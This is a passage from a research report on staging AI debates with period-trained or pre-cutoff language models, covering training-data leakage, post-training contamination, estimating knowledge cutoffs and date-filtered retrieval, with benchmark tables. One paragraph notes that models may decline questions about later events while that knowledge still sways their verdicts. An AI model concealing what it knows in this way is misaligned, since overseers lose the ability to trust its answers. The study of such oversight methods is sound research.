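Checking a cleaned collection with the word list used to clean it proves very little. After Liu's cleaning, the listed words had nearly all disappeared, but Liu notes that this only confirms that the rules ran. Liu then searched for other signs of late text and found at least four whole books probably written after 1840, prefaces from 1914 and 1921, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

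The four books made up 0.05% of Liu's text. The same share of talkie's training text would be 130 million tokens, about a thousand long books. But the overall share matters less than how often the late text mentions the dispute. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, 64 documents per question were enough to give a model a measurable advantage. A few dozen late geology textbooks might help a judge decide whether continents move, but knowing about Roosevelt will not. Researchers therefore have to check for leakage separately for each dispute.

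Outsiders can do this more easily when they can search the training text. Kocur published the Polish collection. talkie's developers released the model, but in April Willison was still hoping they would release the training data too (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

### What the archive leaves out

Even if every text in a collection is correctly dated, the collection can be a distorted sample of what people knew. Besides the tendency to preserve ideas that later won, Evans mentions that some groups left far more diaries and recorded conversations than others, and that people in 1800 had a great deal of practical engineering knowledge they never wrote down. For a scientific dispute, the missing material probably includes private doubts about an instrument or a rival's skill, which may have influenced experts at the time as much as published papers did.

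The training text depends on what libraries choose to scan. Nearly four-fifths of the text in the Wieszcz-XIX collection comes from the Jagiellonian library in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Most were published in Austria-Hungary, although Warsaw, the largest Polish city, belonged to the Russian Empire. A model trained on this collection would reflect what Kraków's newspapers discussed much more than Polish thought in general.

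Harvard's books supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text, and a collection of Royal Society papers supplies 0.13%. The Harvard books also cover science, but the text may include few of the journal exchanges in which scientists answered one another. talkie's sources include scientific journals and patents, though nearly all are in English. Robert Koch published in German, so an English-language model would learn much of his case that germs cause disease from translations and from British and American writers' interpretations.

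These gaps can affect a verdict. A period judge may reject a theory because it found the evidence weak, or because its training text lacked the theory's best defence. Experimenters could supply missing papers during the debate if the model can read documents of that length.

### Pre-training on a limited supply of text

Even the software that splits text into tokens can carry modern language if its list of common words and fragments comes from modern text. Luo and colleagues built their list from their own historical collection. The larger problem in pre-training is the quantity of text. Kocur cites a common rule that a model uses computation efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. talkie and Ranke-4B both have exactly 20. TypewriterLM has only about 7.5, so Luo and colleagues trained on their text about 2.6 times.

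By this rule, a trillion tokens of old text would be enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters. Evans thought that a leading model might need 50 trillion words, and the archives from before 1930 probably contain far less. Money is a smaller obstacle at the present scale, since Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104.

Evans suggests making up the shortage with synthetic text. Another model could paraphrase or rearrange real documents, keeping the content while varying the wording. A modern model might add modern facts, so Evans would first train a weaker model on clean text from the period and then have it write training text for a stronger one.

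The synthetic documents could teach the stronger model to use language better, because they would express each idea in many ways. They would not supply new evidence, though, since paraphrasing a geological survey adds no observations to it. The weaker model would also make mistakes, and repetition would make them look well supported. If a book from after the date slipped into the first collection, its contents could likewise appear in thousands of synthetic documents with nothing to mark them as late. Builders would therefore need to clean the first collection more thoroughly than if they trained on it directly.

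### Post-training without a modern teacher

A model that has only been pre-trained may respond to a debate and a request for a verdict by writing another speech. The Polish models have only been pre-trained, so they can't serve as judges without further work. But post-training normally uses example conversations written by present-day people or models, and these would introduce present-day knowledge.

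To train talkie to converse, Levine and colleagues first turned old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias into pairs of requests and replies. An encyclopedia's entry on steam engines, for instance, can serve as the reply to someone who asks how a steam engine works. Next, talkie wrote replies to new requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and a training method called direct preference optimization made talkie more likely to write the kind of reply that Claude preferred. During this stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

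Claude can pass on modern knowledge in the preference stage without writing any of the training text. Suppose talkie generates one reply saying that continents move and another saying that they don't, and Claude rates the first higher. Training then makes that reply more likely, even though talkie has been given no new evidence. One such rating would have little effect, but many could train talkie to favor theories that a modern reader finds sensible. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, not whether its science was right, but a judge with modern knowledge may still rate correct answers higher.

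Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback inevitably makes talkie behave in anachronistic ways. After it, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. That habit is probably harmless in a judge, but modern opinions about science would spoil the test. There is little sign that the feedback taught talkie many facts from after its cutoff. On HISTORY-EVENT, Luo and colleagues' benchmark of dated events, talkie showed some knowledge of 0.3% of post-cutoff events before post-training and 0.9% afterwards, and much of that rise may come from its becoming better at answering questions in general. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to replace Claude with their own period models as judges.

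Another approach is to start with modern training examples and remove the ones that depend on the date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to check every example and kept only those that mentioned no real events, real people, specific dates or popular culture. Most examples passed because they dealt with formatting, mathematics or programming. This filter removes many facts with little effort, but Luo and colleagues object that it leaves modern vocabulary and style.

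Luo and colleagues instead restrict the words in each training reply, which they call lexical grounding. They start with a passage $p$ from before the cutoff. Let $V(p)$ be the set of words in the passage and $A$ a short list of function words, such as "the", "this" and the pronouns. A reply $y$ is acceptable only if

$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A ,$$

which means that every word must come from the passage or the list. Any number in the reply must also be in the passage. A program discards replies that break the rule, with some allowance for different endings of the same word and for words that OCR has split or joined. If a passage blames malaria on the vapours of marshes, the reply can say that the fever comes from marsh vapour, but it cannot mention mosquitoes.

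They first made 1,000 examples this way. Claude Opus wrote a request to fit each reply, and people checked the results for knowledge from after the cutoff date. For one version, they added thirty longer dialogues. Half of these came from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with replies copied word for word from the speeches, which makes them useful practice for a debater. To get more examples, they trained TypewriterLM itself to write the requests, which resembles Evans's idea of using a period model to produce training text. After another model filtered the results, 287,860 pairs remained.

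The restriction applies only to the training replies. The model can still output anything stored in its weights when used, and the version trained on the larger set could output that the International Labour Organization was established in 1919. Luo and colleagues have not found the source of that answer. Modern models also generated the first set of requests and selected which pairs to keep, so some modern influence remains, though much less than when a modern model generates the replies.

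Lexical grounding may also teach the wrong skill for a debate. A model that practises restating one passage learns to stay close to its source, but a debater has to answer new objections and a judge has to compare conflicting accounts. Experimenters could adapt the rule to allow any word that appears in a set of opposing period documents, so that replies could weigh one author against another.

The restriction seems to cause only a modest loss in measured performance. Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a period model trained on freely written replies by modern models. A modern model used as a grader preferred the TypewriterLM version trained on the small set in 46.5% of comparisons and the version trained on the larger set in 42.0%. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so these figures may understate the loss. On a separate test of following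 precise instructions, the version trained on the larger set did not differ significantly from talkie on three of four measures.

### Whether these models can argue and judge

Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report a test in which a period model argues a case or judges a debate. Their other results give some idea of how well such a model might do. Luo and colleagues tested several models on school science questions and on choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. The table shows the percentage of right answers before post-training. Guessing would give about 25%.

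| Model | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, from 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, from 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

TypewriterLM is barely better than guessing on the harder science questions. talkie does somewhat better than GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with about an eighth as many parameters. Both do much worse than Qwen3-4B, a small model by today's standards.

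These tests are partly unfair to period models, because they use modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the everyday situations in the prose of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. talkie scored 52.3%, almost as high as Qwen3-4B. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic. An experimenter should therefore write the debate in the language of the period, both to help the model perform well and to avoid leaks.

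A period model's familiarity with the language of its time won't make up for weak reasoning. Levine and colleagues gave period models a few sample programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to a sample. In the best example, a model saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of reversing an operation, but following a dispute about mountain formation through three rounds of objections is much harder.

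The models also recall little of what they were trained on. On HISTORY-EVENT, the instruction-tuned talkie correctly recalled 34.5% of events from before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM at most 6.2%. A debater built on such a model would lack much of the period's evidence unless someone supplied it.

These models have little room for evidence in the prompt. *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a copy of talkie's documentation on Hugging Face, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text the model can handle at once. That is roughly 1,500 words for the question, the evidence and all the speeches. TypewriterLM can take 8,192 tokens, perhaps enough for a short debate and a few extracts, but not for a long scientific paper as well.

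Existing debate experiments give little reason to expect that such a model would judge well. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B became much less accurate after reading debates. It is about the same size as Qwen3-4B, which scored higher than every period model in the table. talkie could probably produce a fluent speech in the style of 1930, and it might manage a very short exchange. But debate depends on finding the weak point in an opponent's argument, and it is doubtful that talkie could do this.

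### Telling a weak judge from a failed debate

If talkie judges a debate and rejects a theory that later proved right, the experimenter cannot tell why from the verdict alone. The evidence available in 1930 may have favoured the other side, in which case the verdict was reasonable. The debate may have failed because the better case lost to a more persuasive one. Or talkie may not have understood the speeches.

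A weak judge can hide a real benefit from debate in much the same way that a judge's memory can. Let $c$ be the share of debates that the judge can follow. In those it is right with probability $a$, and in the rest it guesses between the two answers. Its overall accuracy is

$$A = c\,a + \frac{1-c}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A - \frac{1}{2} = c\left(a - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Suppose good debates lead a judge that understands them to the truth 75% of the time. If talkie can follow only a fifth of them and guesses on the rest, it will be right 55% of the time. Its advantage over guessing shrinks from 25 points to 5, so the experimenter needs roughly 25 times as many debates to distinguish its accuracy from chance, and there may not be that many suitable disputes. A judge that can't follow a debate also may not guess at random. It might favour the longer or the last speech, which could push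 its accuracy below 50%.

The period debaters can cause the same confusion. If neither can explain the evidence, even an excellent judge will learn nothing from them, and the poor result will not show what capable debaters would have achieved.

Experimenters can test whether the judge itself is weak by giving it debates about invented questions. They could describe an imaginary island in the language of 1930, supply a few facts that settle a dispute about it, and write clear speeches for both sides. A competent reader would get the answer right. If talkie gets it wrong, its verdicts on real disputes cannot show that debate failed. If talkie does well on such tests, a wrong verdict on a real dispute is more likely to be due to the evidence or the debaters. Historians' estimates of the justified verdict could help distinguish between those two causes.

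If talkie fails on the invented questions, the modern twin can also help show why. If the twin fails too, models of this size and training are probably too weak for the task. If only talkie fails, the likelier cause is its training text, and cleaner scans or a larger collection might help. But the twin can't replace talkie in the historical debates, because its web text almost certainly includes the outcomes of the well-known ones.

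## Models whose training ended before the dispute was settled

Present-day models can follow a long scientific argument, which period models such as talkie probably cannot. If an experimenter picks a dispute that scientists settled after a present-day model's knowledge cutoff, the outcome will not be in the model's weights. The experimenter does not have to train a new model or have an existing one simulate ignorance. But knowledge cutoffs are only approximate, and few disputes end soon after a model's cutoff.

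### A recent case

Wu, Lu and colleagues built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026 (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). One advance concerns morphine and fentanyl, which relieve pain by activating a protein called the mu opioid receptor but also slow breathing. Pharmacologists would like to separate the two effects. In December 2025, a study in mice reported some success with compounds that make the receptor favour releasing a signalling molecule, GTP, over binding it. Small doses of these compounds strengthened the pain relief from both drugs without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

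GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff is August 2025, four months earlier. When Wu and colleagues asked it which of four approaches was most likely to succeed by December, it chose a different one, drugs that activate the receptor only weakly. It also predicted that a result like this one would not appear until November 2029. We would expect such answers from a model that had not seen the study, though a model can also be wrong about something it has read.

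Anyone staging a debate on this would first have to check what was already public in August. Biologists often post a preprint months before the journal publishes the paper, so the journal's date is not enough. Wu and colleagues searched several databases, including preprint servers, and used the earliest date they found. Such databases may not list a conference talk or patent application in which the biologists described their idea, so the experimenter should look for those too.

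The opioid study would still make a poor debate question. A debate needs a result that rules one side out, but this study supports one approach without showing that the others fail, so a judge who backed a rival approach would not clearly be wrong.

A single new study may also turn out to be wrong, as Lippincott's study of polywater did. Waiting a few years makes the answer key more reliable, but by then the newest models will have been trained on text that reports the outcome.

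Disputes also tend to end gradually. If a model's training text ended in mid-1970, it could include Lippincott's later doubts but not Rousseau's refutation. Those doubts are legitimate evidence in a debate whose cutoff date is also mid-1970, but they would be leakage in one set in June 1969.

### Why a reported cutoff is only approximate

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished the cutoff that a developer reports from the "effective cutoff". The effective cutoff is the date of the version of a source, such as Wikipedia, that best matches what the model has learned. One model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

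They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated the average perplexity for each month, leaving out extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

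Models trained on a dataset called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. Another model, RedPajama, had its lowest perplexity on versions from around mid-2019, even though its training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Much of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new crawl collects many old pages. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023. Software meant to remove duplicates missed many, including pairs of documents that differed only in their spacing.

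An experimenter who wants to keep a dispute's outcome out of a debate needs the latest date of anything in the model's training text, which can be years after its effective cutoff. RedPajama has an early effective cutoff, but its training text included an encyclopedia from 2023, so it may well be able to give the outcome of a dispute that ended in 2021. The effective cutoff is more useful for judging whether a model's information is out of date.

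In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' cutoffs by asking them about the news. This method also works for models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. They chose 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 that people could not reliably have answered beforehand, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. A model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average grade changed abruptly. The table shows three of the results.

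| Model | Reported cutoff | Measured drops | Average grade before, between and after the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first round of pre-training ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of later text. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, was probably trained on little text from the ten months before its reported cutoff. Any model's training data probably contains less text about events shortly before its cutoff, because people continue to write about an event for years and the data includes only what they wrote before the cutoff. But a small amount of text could reveal how a dispute ended. If scientists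 settled it in early 2024, the experimenter should assume that GPT-OSS-120B's training data included the outcome.

Refusals can hide how much a model knows. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. Developers may train a model to decline questions about anything after a stated date, even if its training data covers later events. A judge that won't state a dispute's outcome might still let that outcome influence its verdict. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable than testing it with questions about events. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

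The questions also come from general news outlets, so they are weak evidence of when scientific papers stopped entering the training text. An experimenter could write similar questions about recent findings in the same field as the dispute.

Post-training can add newer text, and Pęzik and colleagues suspect that some of the separate drops reflect separate stages of training. If anyone can download a model's weights, its release date is a firm upper limit on the date of its training text, because the stored file cannot contain anything written later. Pęzik and colleagues caution that the release date is less reliable for a model available only through the developer's service. The developer could replace the model without changing its name or telling anyone, or connect it to a search tool. The safest combination is therefore a downloaded model and a dispute that ended after the model's release.

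### The shrinking window

CUSP shows how quickly usable disputes run out for the newest and most capable models. The table shows how many of CUSP's 6,411 yes-or-no questions concern events after each model's reported cutoff.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Questions before the cutoff | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0 | 6,411 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 0 | 6,411 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 949 | 5,462 |
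| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 1,198 | 5,213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 2,516 | 3,895 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 4,577 | 1,834 |

CUSP draws on thousands of papers, so it still has many questions from after GPT-5.4's training ended, but disputes suitable for a debate are far rarer. If scientists had settled twenty such disputes over the same 27 months, distributed over time like CUSP's questions, about six would have been settled after GPT-5.4's training ended.

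Comparing several models narrows the choice further. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be their cutoffs, and suppose that a dispute began at date $b$ and ended at date $e$. All the models can know of the dispute without knowing its outcome only if

$$b < \min_i c_i \quad \text{and} \quad e > \max_i c_i .$$

To compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, for example, an experimenter needs a dispute that began before October 2023 and ended after August 2025. GPT-5.4 may also have been trained on 22 months of evidence that GPT-4o's training data lacks. If GPT-5.4 judges better, the cause could be the extra evidence rather than better reasoning, so the experimenter should give both models the same documents.

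For any one model, the window grows over time. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a reported cutoff of January, so at first only four months of disputes were available. A few years later there may be enough disputes, but the model will be far behind the newest ones and its developer may have retired it. Developers can also withdraw openly released models. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) could not directly compare the models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* with a rival series trained on dated financial text, because its makers had removed it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

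Researchers can avoid some of this by keeping copies of open models. A stored copy of LLaMA 3.3 can now be tested on nearly three years of later disputes, although it was the weakest of the six models at identifying the approach behind an advance. Researchers can also stage debates now on open disputes, store the verdicts and score them once the disputes are settled. Wu and colleagues included a set of forecasting questions of this kind, which they call a time capsule. The outcomes can't leak because they don't exist yet, but an experimenter who later thinks of a better debate procedure may no longer have the same models to test it on.

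Questions settled within the window also tend to be ones that an experiment or measurement can answer quickly. Half of CUSP's advances are in biology or AI, and Wu and colleagues took the natural-science ones from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, choosing papers with clearly measurable outcomes. A dispute like the one over continental drift, which took decades of accumulating evidence to settle, is unlikely to end in the year after a model's cutoff. Researchers want to use debate for conceptual questions that are more like these slow disputes, so success on recent cases may not carry over to them.

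### Whether ignorant models can judge

The CUSP results give some indication of how uncertain a judge would be at the start and whether evidence could improve its answer. Wu and colleagues asked six models whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which of four approaches would achieve it, how one might achieve it, and when it would become public. On events after the models' cutoffs, none answered more than 52.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, barely better than guessing. They were much better at picking the right approach out of four, scoring from 43.4% (LLaMA 3.3) to 79.2% (GPT-5.4).

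Surprisingly, the models did little better on events before their cutoffs than on later ones. GPT-5.4 scored 1.2 percentage points higher on the earlier yes-or-no questions and 3.8 points higher on the choice of approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.1 points lower on the earlier yes-or-no questions. Models may therefore recall little about a specialised finding even if it appeared before their training ended. That would make the share of remembered cases, $L$, small for obscure recent results.

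The yes-or-no scores are a poor measure of how well these models would judge a scientific dispute, because whether a result appears by December depends on who runs the experiment and how fast they work, as well as on whether the claim is true. GPT-5.4 answered "no" about the opioid result partly because such a specific finding seemed unlikely to appear by the deadline. That is a sensible argument about timing, but it leaves open whether the compounds work. In a debate, the experimenter can drop the deadline and ask only whether the claim is true.

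Wu and colleagues also tested whether more evidence would help by letting the models search for information on 500 of the advances, either only in material from before the cutoff or without restriction. On advances after its cutoff, searching pre-cutoff material raised GPT-5.4's score for estimating dates by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44. Wu and colleagues call this 0.44 difference a forecasting gap. But a model with unrestricted search can look up the date, so the gap partly reflects information that no forecaster could have had.

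Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same documents on 100 advances in AI. The people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right approach 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. This suggests that the documents contained useful evidence that GPT-4o missed and that a debater might point out to a judge. However, many of the advances had already happened when the people took part. They had instructions to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones might use the documents better.

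*Large language models surpass human experts* reports that models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience experiments better than experts did, and were right more often when they were more confident. In CUSP, by contrast, all six models were overconfident on the yes-or-no questions, with stated confidence differing from accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points on average. One likely reason for the difference is that predicting the outcome of a given experiment does not require guessing whether anybody will run it in time. Judging a dispute is closer to predicting the outcome of a given experiment, so CUSP may make present-day models look worse as judges than they are.

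### Series with a cutoff for each year

Some researchers have trained series of similar models, each on text ending in a different year, mostly to test predictions about financial markets without letting a model read what happened next. An experimenter could choose a dispute from the past two decades and use the model whose training text ended just before the outcome, rather than wait for a new dispute to end.

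Kocur describes one such series, TiMaGPT, as twelve models the size of the smallest GPT-2, each trained from scratch. Songrun He and colleagues made two more, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fourth.

| Series | Parameters | Yearly cutoffs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | About 124 million | 2011 to 2022 | Old versions of Wikipedia pages, and news |
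| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 1999 to 2024 | Dated web pages, news and scientific publications |
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | 1999 to 2024 | The same as ChronoBERT |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013 to 2024 | Web pages, about 100 billion tokens for each model |

With only 7 billion tokens of suitable text from before 2000, He and colleagues trained the first ChronoGPT model on it about ten times. They made each later model by training the previous year's model further on new text. Yan and colleagues trained every DatedGPT model from scratch and dated each web page by when Common Crawl collected it. A page collected in 2015 may have been on the web since the 1990s, but it can't have been written in 2016. These dates can therefore be too late but not too early, so the errors don't let later text into a model's training data. A library catalogue that files a journal under the year it began can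 let later text in, because it dates the later issues too early.

To look for leaks, He and colleagues had the models fill in missing names. ChronoGPT named the right US president in 77 of 78 cases from before its cutoffs and in 4 of 78 from after them. All four later successes were Donald Trump's return in 2025. The models for 2017 to 2020 probably got it right by repeating the last name on the list. Neither series could name any of six major events, such as the Brexit referendum and the coronavirus pandemic, before its training text reached them, though six well-known events are a small test. ChronoBERT's 2022 model also failed to complete the name ChatGPT, although OpenAI had released the chatbot that November. This is another sign that models learn little about the last weeks before their cutoffs.

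A good test word is one that nobody could have guessed. In *DatedGPT*, a conference poster about the same series, Yan and Tang cite an experiment in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and predicted the risks for 2020. The model mentioned COVID-19 in 6.8% of its outputs, although the term did not exist in 2019. For their own test, Yan and Tang gave each DatedGPT model an unfinished sentence about a top concern for the US economy in 2020 and measured the probability that the next word would be "Covid".

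DatedGPT-2020 gave a probability of 26.4% to "Covid" and 38.3% to Joe Biden as the name of the president-elect. Its training data must therefore include text from during the pandemic, and probably from after the November election. Yet Yan and colleagues' paper describes the model as trained only on data available before 2020. The poster and the paper may describe different versions, but an experimenter who took the paper's description literally could use the model for a dispute that ended in the summer of 2020 and leak the outcome. Experimenters therefore need to check whether a model's year label refers to the start or the end of that year.

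Yan and colleagues also measured perplexity on 10,000 news headlines from each year. The 2020 model's perplexity began to rise steadily around its cutoff, which suggests that most of its training text was written before then. But an average over thousands of headlines would hardly change if the training text also included a few dozen later documents about one dispute.

Post-training may have exposed the DatedGPT models to more information from after their cutoff dates. Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B remove time-sensitive examples, such as a request for the script of a particular television episode, from three public collections. But they also had it write responses to each year's financial headlines and earnings calls, and they used these responses to train the DatedGPT models to make predictions. Llama's training data probably covered what later happened to many of those companies,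 so its responses could teach a model with an early cutoff to favour the ones that later did well.

These models are also too weak to judge a debate. On exam questions from many academic subjects, the chat versions of DatedGPT scored between 23.5% and 25.7%, where guessing would give 25%. The first ChronoGPT scored 37% at choosing sensible continuations of everyday situations, compared with 48% for GPT-2 XL. ChronoBERT fills in missing words and cannot write a speech. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) later released chat models with open, fixed weights, which at least lets other researchers repeat an experiment exactly.

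Leakage can also go undetected when a model is weak. Yan and colleagues tested whether foreknowledge helped the 2024 models predict share prices in earlier years. They found a clear benefit for DatedGPT but no significant one for ChronoGPT, which they connect with ChronoGPT's generally weak predictions. A model that has read the outcome may fail to use it, so finding no benefit is weak evidence against leakage unless the model is good at the task.

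## Limiting the documents to those of the period

An experimenter can also control what a present-day model reads. The debaters and the judge get only documents dated before the cutoff, and the debaters may cite only those documents as evidence. This doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the participants are truly ignorant of the outcome only if they are also period models or models whose training ended before scientists settled the dispute.

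Those models need documents from the period too, because they recall little of the evidence in their training text. The documents can come from a search engine with a date filter, a frozen snapshot of the web, or an evidence file, which is a fixed set of documents that the experimenter assembles by hand. Forecasting researchers have measured how much later information leaks through search engines and snapshots, but nobody seems to have done the same for evidence files on old scientific disputes.

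### What a date filter lets through

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on settled questions from Metaculus. They set each filter to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. They had GPT-OSS-120B score every page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (the page gave the answer).

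| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page of major leakage (3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also scored 134 of the pages. Their scores matched the model's exactly on 76% of them and mostly differed by one step on the rest. The percentages are therefore approximate, but no plausible correction to them would show that these filters are safe.

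El Lahib and colleagues then had the same model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no documents and 0.108 with the pages that leaked strongly, although there were fewer than five per question. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, so the difference measures how much a leak helps when there is one. The average inflation would be smaller over a set that included questions without a leak.

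With only clean pages, about 74 per question, the score was 0.242, practically the same as with no pages. Other experiments have found that clean documents help. One likely reason for the difference is that El Lahib and colleagues cut off the evidence when the question opened, often long before the answer came, while the experiments that found a benefit allowed evidence from the last days before the answer. The cutoff probably matters in scientific disputes too. A judge would learn much more about polywater from documents from December 1970 than from documents from June 1969, so an experimenter who moves the cutoff date also changes how hard the question is.

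Later information reached the filtered results in four ways. Often somebody had updated the page. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the filter returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. In other cases, newer material appeared around an old article. A 2016 article on the same subject had a box of related stories, one of which mentioned a launch in December 2023.

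Some pages also had the wrong date. One listed its last update as 2020 but included Finland's joining NATO in 2023. The least obvious leak was an omission. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had broken out by 2024. In the same way, a chronology of physics that leaves out N-rays would reveal that they were later discredited.

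Leakage was worse for older cutoffs. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because people had more time to update the older pages. A date filter is close to useless for a dispute from 1930, since the web is only about 35 years old. Any scan of a 1930 paper went online decades after the paper was published, and the page that holds it usually has a modern description and links to modern work.

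### Saving the evidence while the question is open

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, explain the fault in these filters with two equations. Let $W_t$ be everything on the web up to time $t$, and let $S(Q, W)$ be the results that a search engine returns for queries $Q$ on the web $W$. An experimenter who searches at some later time $T$ and filters by date gets

$$E_t^{\text{date}} = \{\, d \in S(Q, W_T) : \text{date}(d) \le t \,\}.$$

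This set depends on $W_T$, the later web, and on whatever date each page reports. Tao and colleagues instead ran their queries $Q_t$ at time $t$ and stored what came back. For search provider $k$, the stored evidence is

$$E_t^{(k)} = S_k(Q_t, W_t) \subseteq W_t .$$

Every page in this set was captured no later than $t$, so nothing in it can come from after $t$, whatever date the page carries. The limit on what anyone could have known is therefore set by capture time instead of publication date.

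Tao and colleagues collected evidence in this way for 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Starting in September 2026, they queried four commercial search services every two days and stored over 131,000 results. They later reran some of the queries for 60 settled questions and had a model judge which results contained later information. The table compares these repeat searches with the results that one of the services, Tavily, returned before the events.

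| Search results | Items that leak, unfiltered | Items that leak, date-filtered | Questions given away, unfiltered | Questions given away, date-filtered | Brier score from filtered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, repeated later | 42% | 18% | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later | 31% | 27% | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated later | 32% | 17% | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel, repeated later | 37% | no such filter | 90% | no such filter | none |
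| Tavily, stored at the time | 3% | not needed | 10% | not needed | 0.224 |

The stored results score above zero because the judge raised some false alarms and a few answers were already public. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the cutoff, but it passed the 61% that had no date. A filter that also dropped undated pages would lose most of the evidence, since only 36.8% of the documents Tao and colleagues collected had a date. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had a date later than the day of collection. Most of these were previews that carried the date of a coming event, and publishers later replace such previews with the result.

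Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model released before the questions opened, made the forecasts. With Exa's filtered results it scored 0.080, far better than the betting markets' 0.176 just before the events, which suggests that the results contained the answers.

Clean evidence helped in this experiment. Gemini's score improved from 0.300 without documents to 0.218 with the stored ones. All the other models improved too, though some of these gains could have been due to chance.

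An experimenter can use this approach for disputes that are open now by storing the evidence every few months until scientists settle them. The approach cannot recover what a search would have returned in 1930. Bound volumes are a partial substitute because their text doesn't change after printing. If a library stamped a volume with its date of arrival, that date can serve the same purpose as Tao and colleagues' time of capture.

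### Why intact old pages still leak through their ranking

Even if a collection contains only unaltered pages from before the cutoff date, today's search engine uses links, clicks and associations gathered after that date to choose which ten of thousands of pages to return. When Paleka and colleagues searched pages from before 2020 for "jan 6", one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected January 6 with the Electoral College before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

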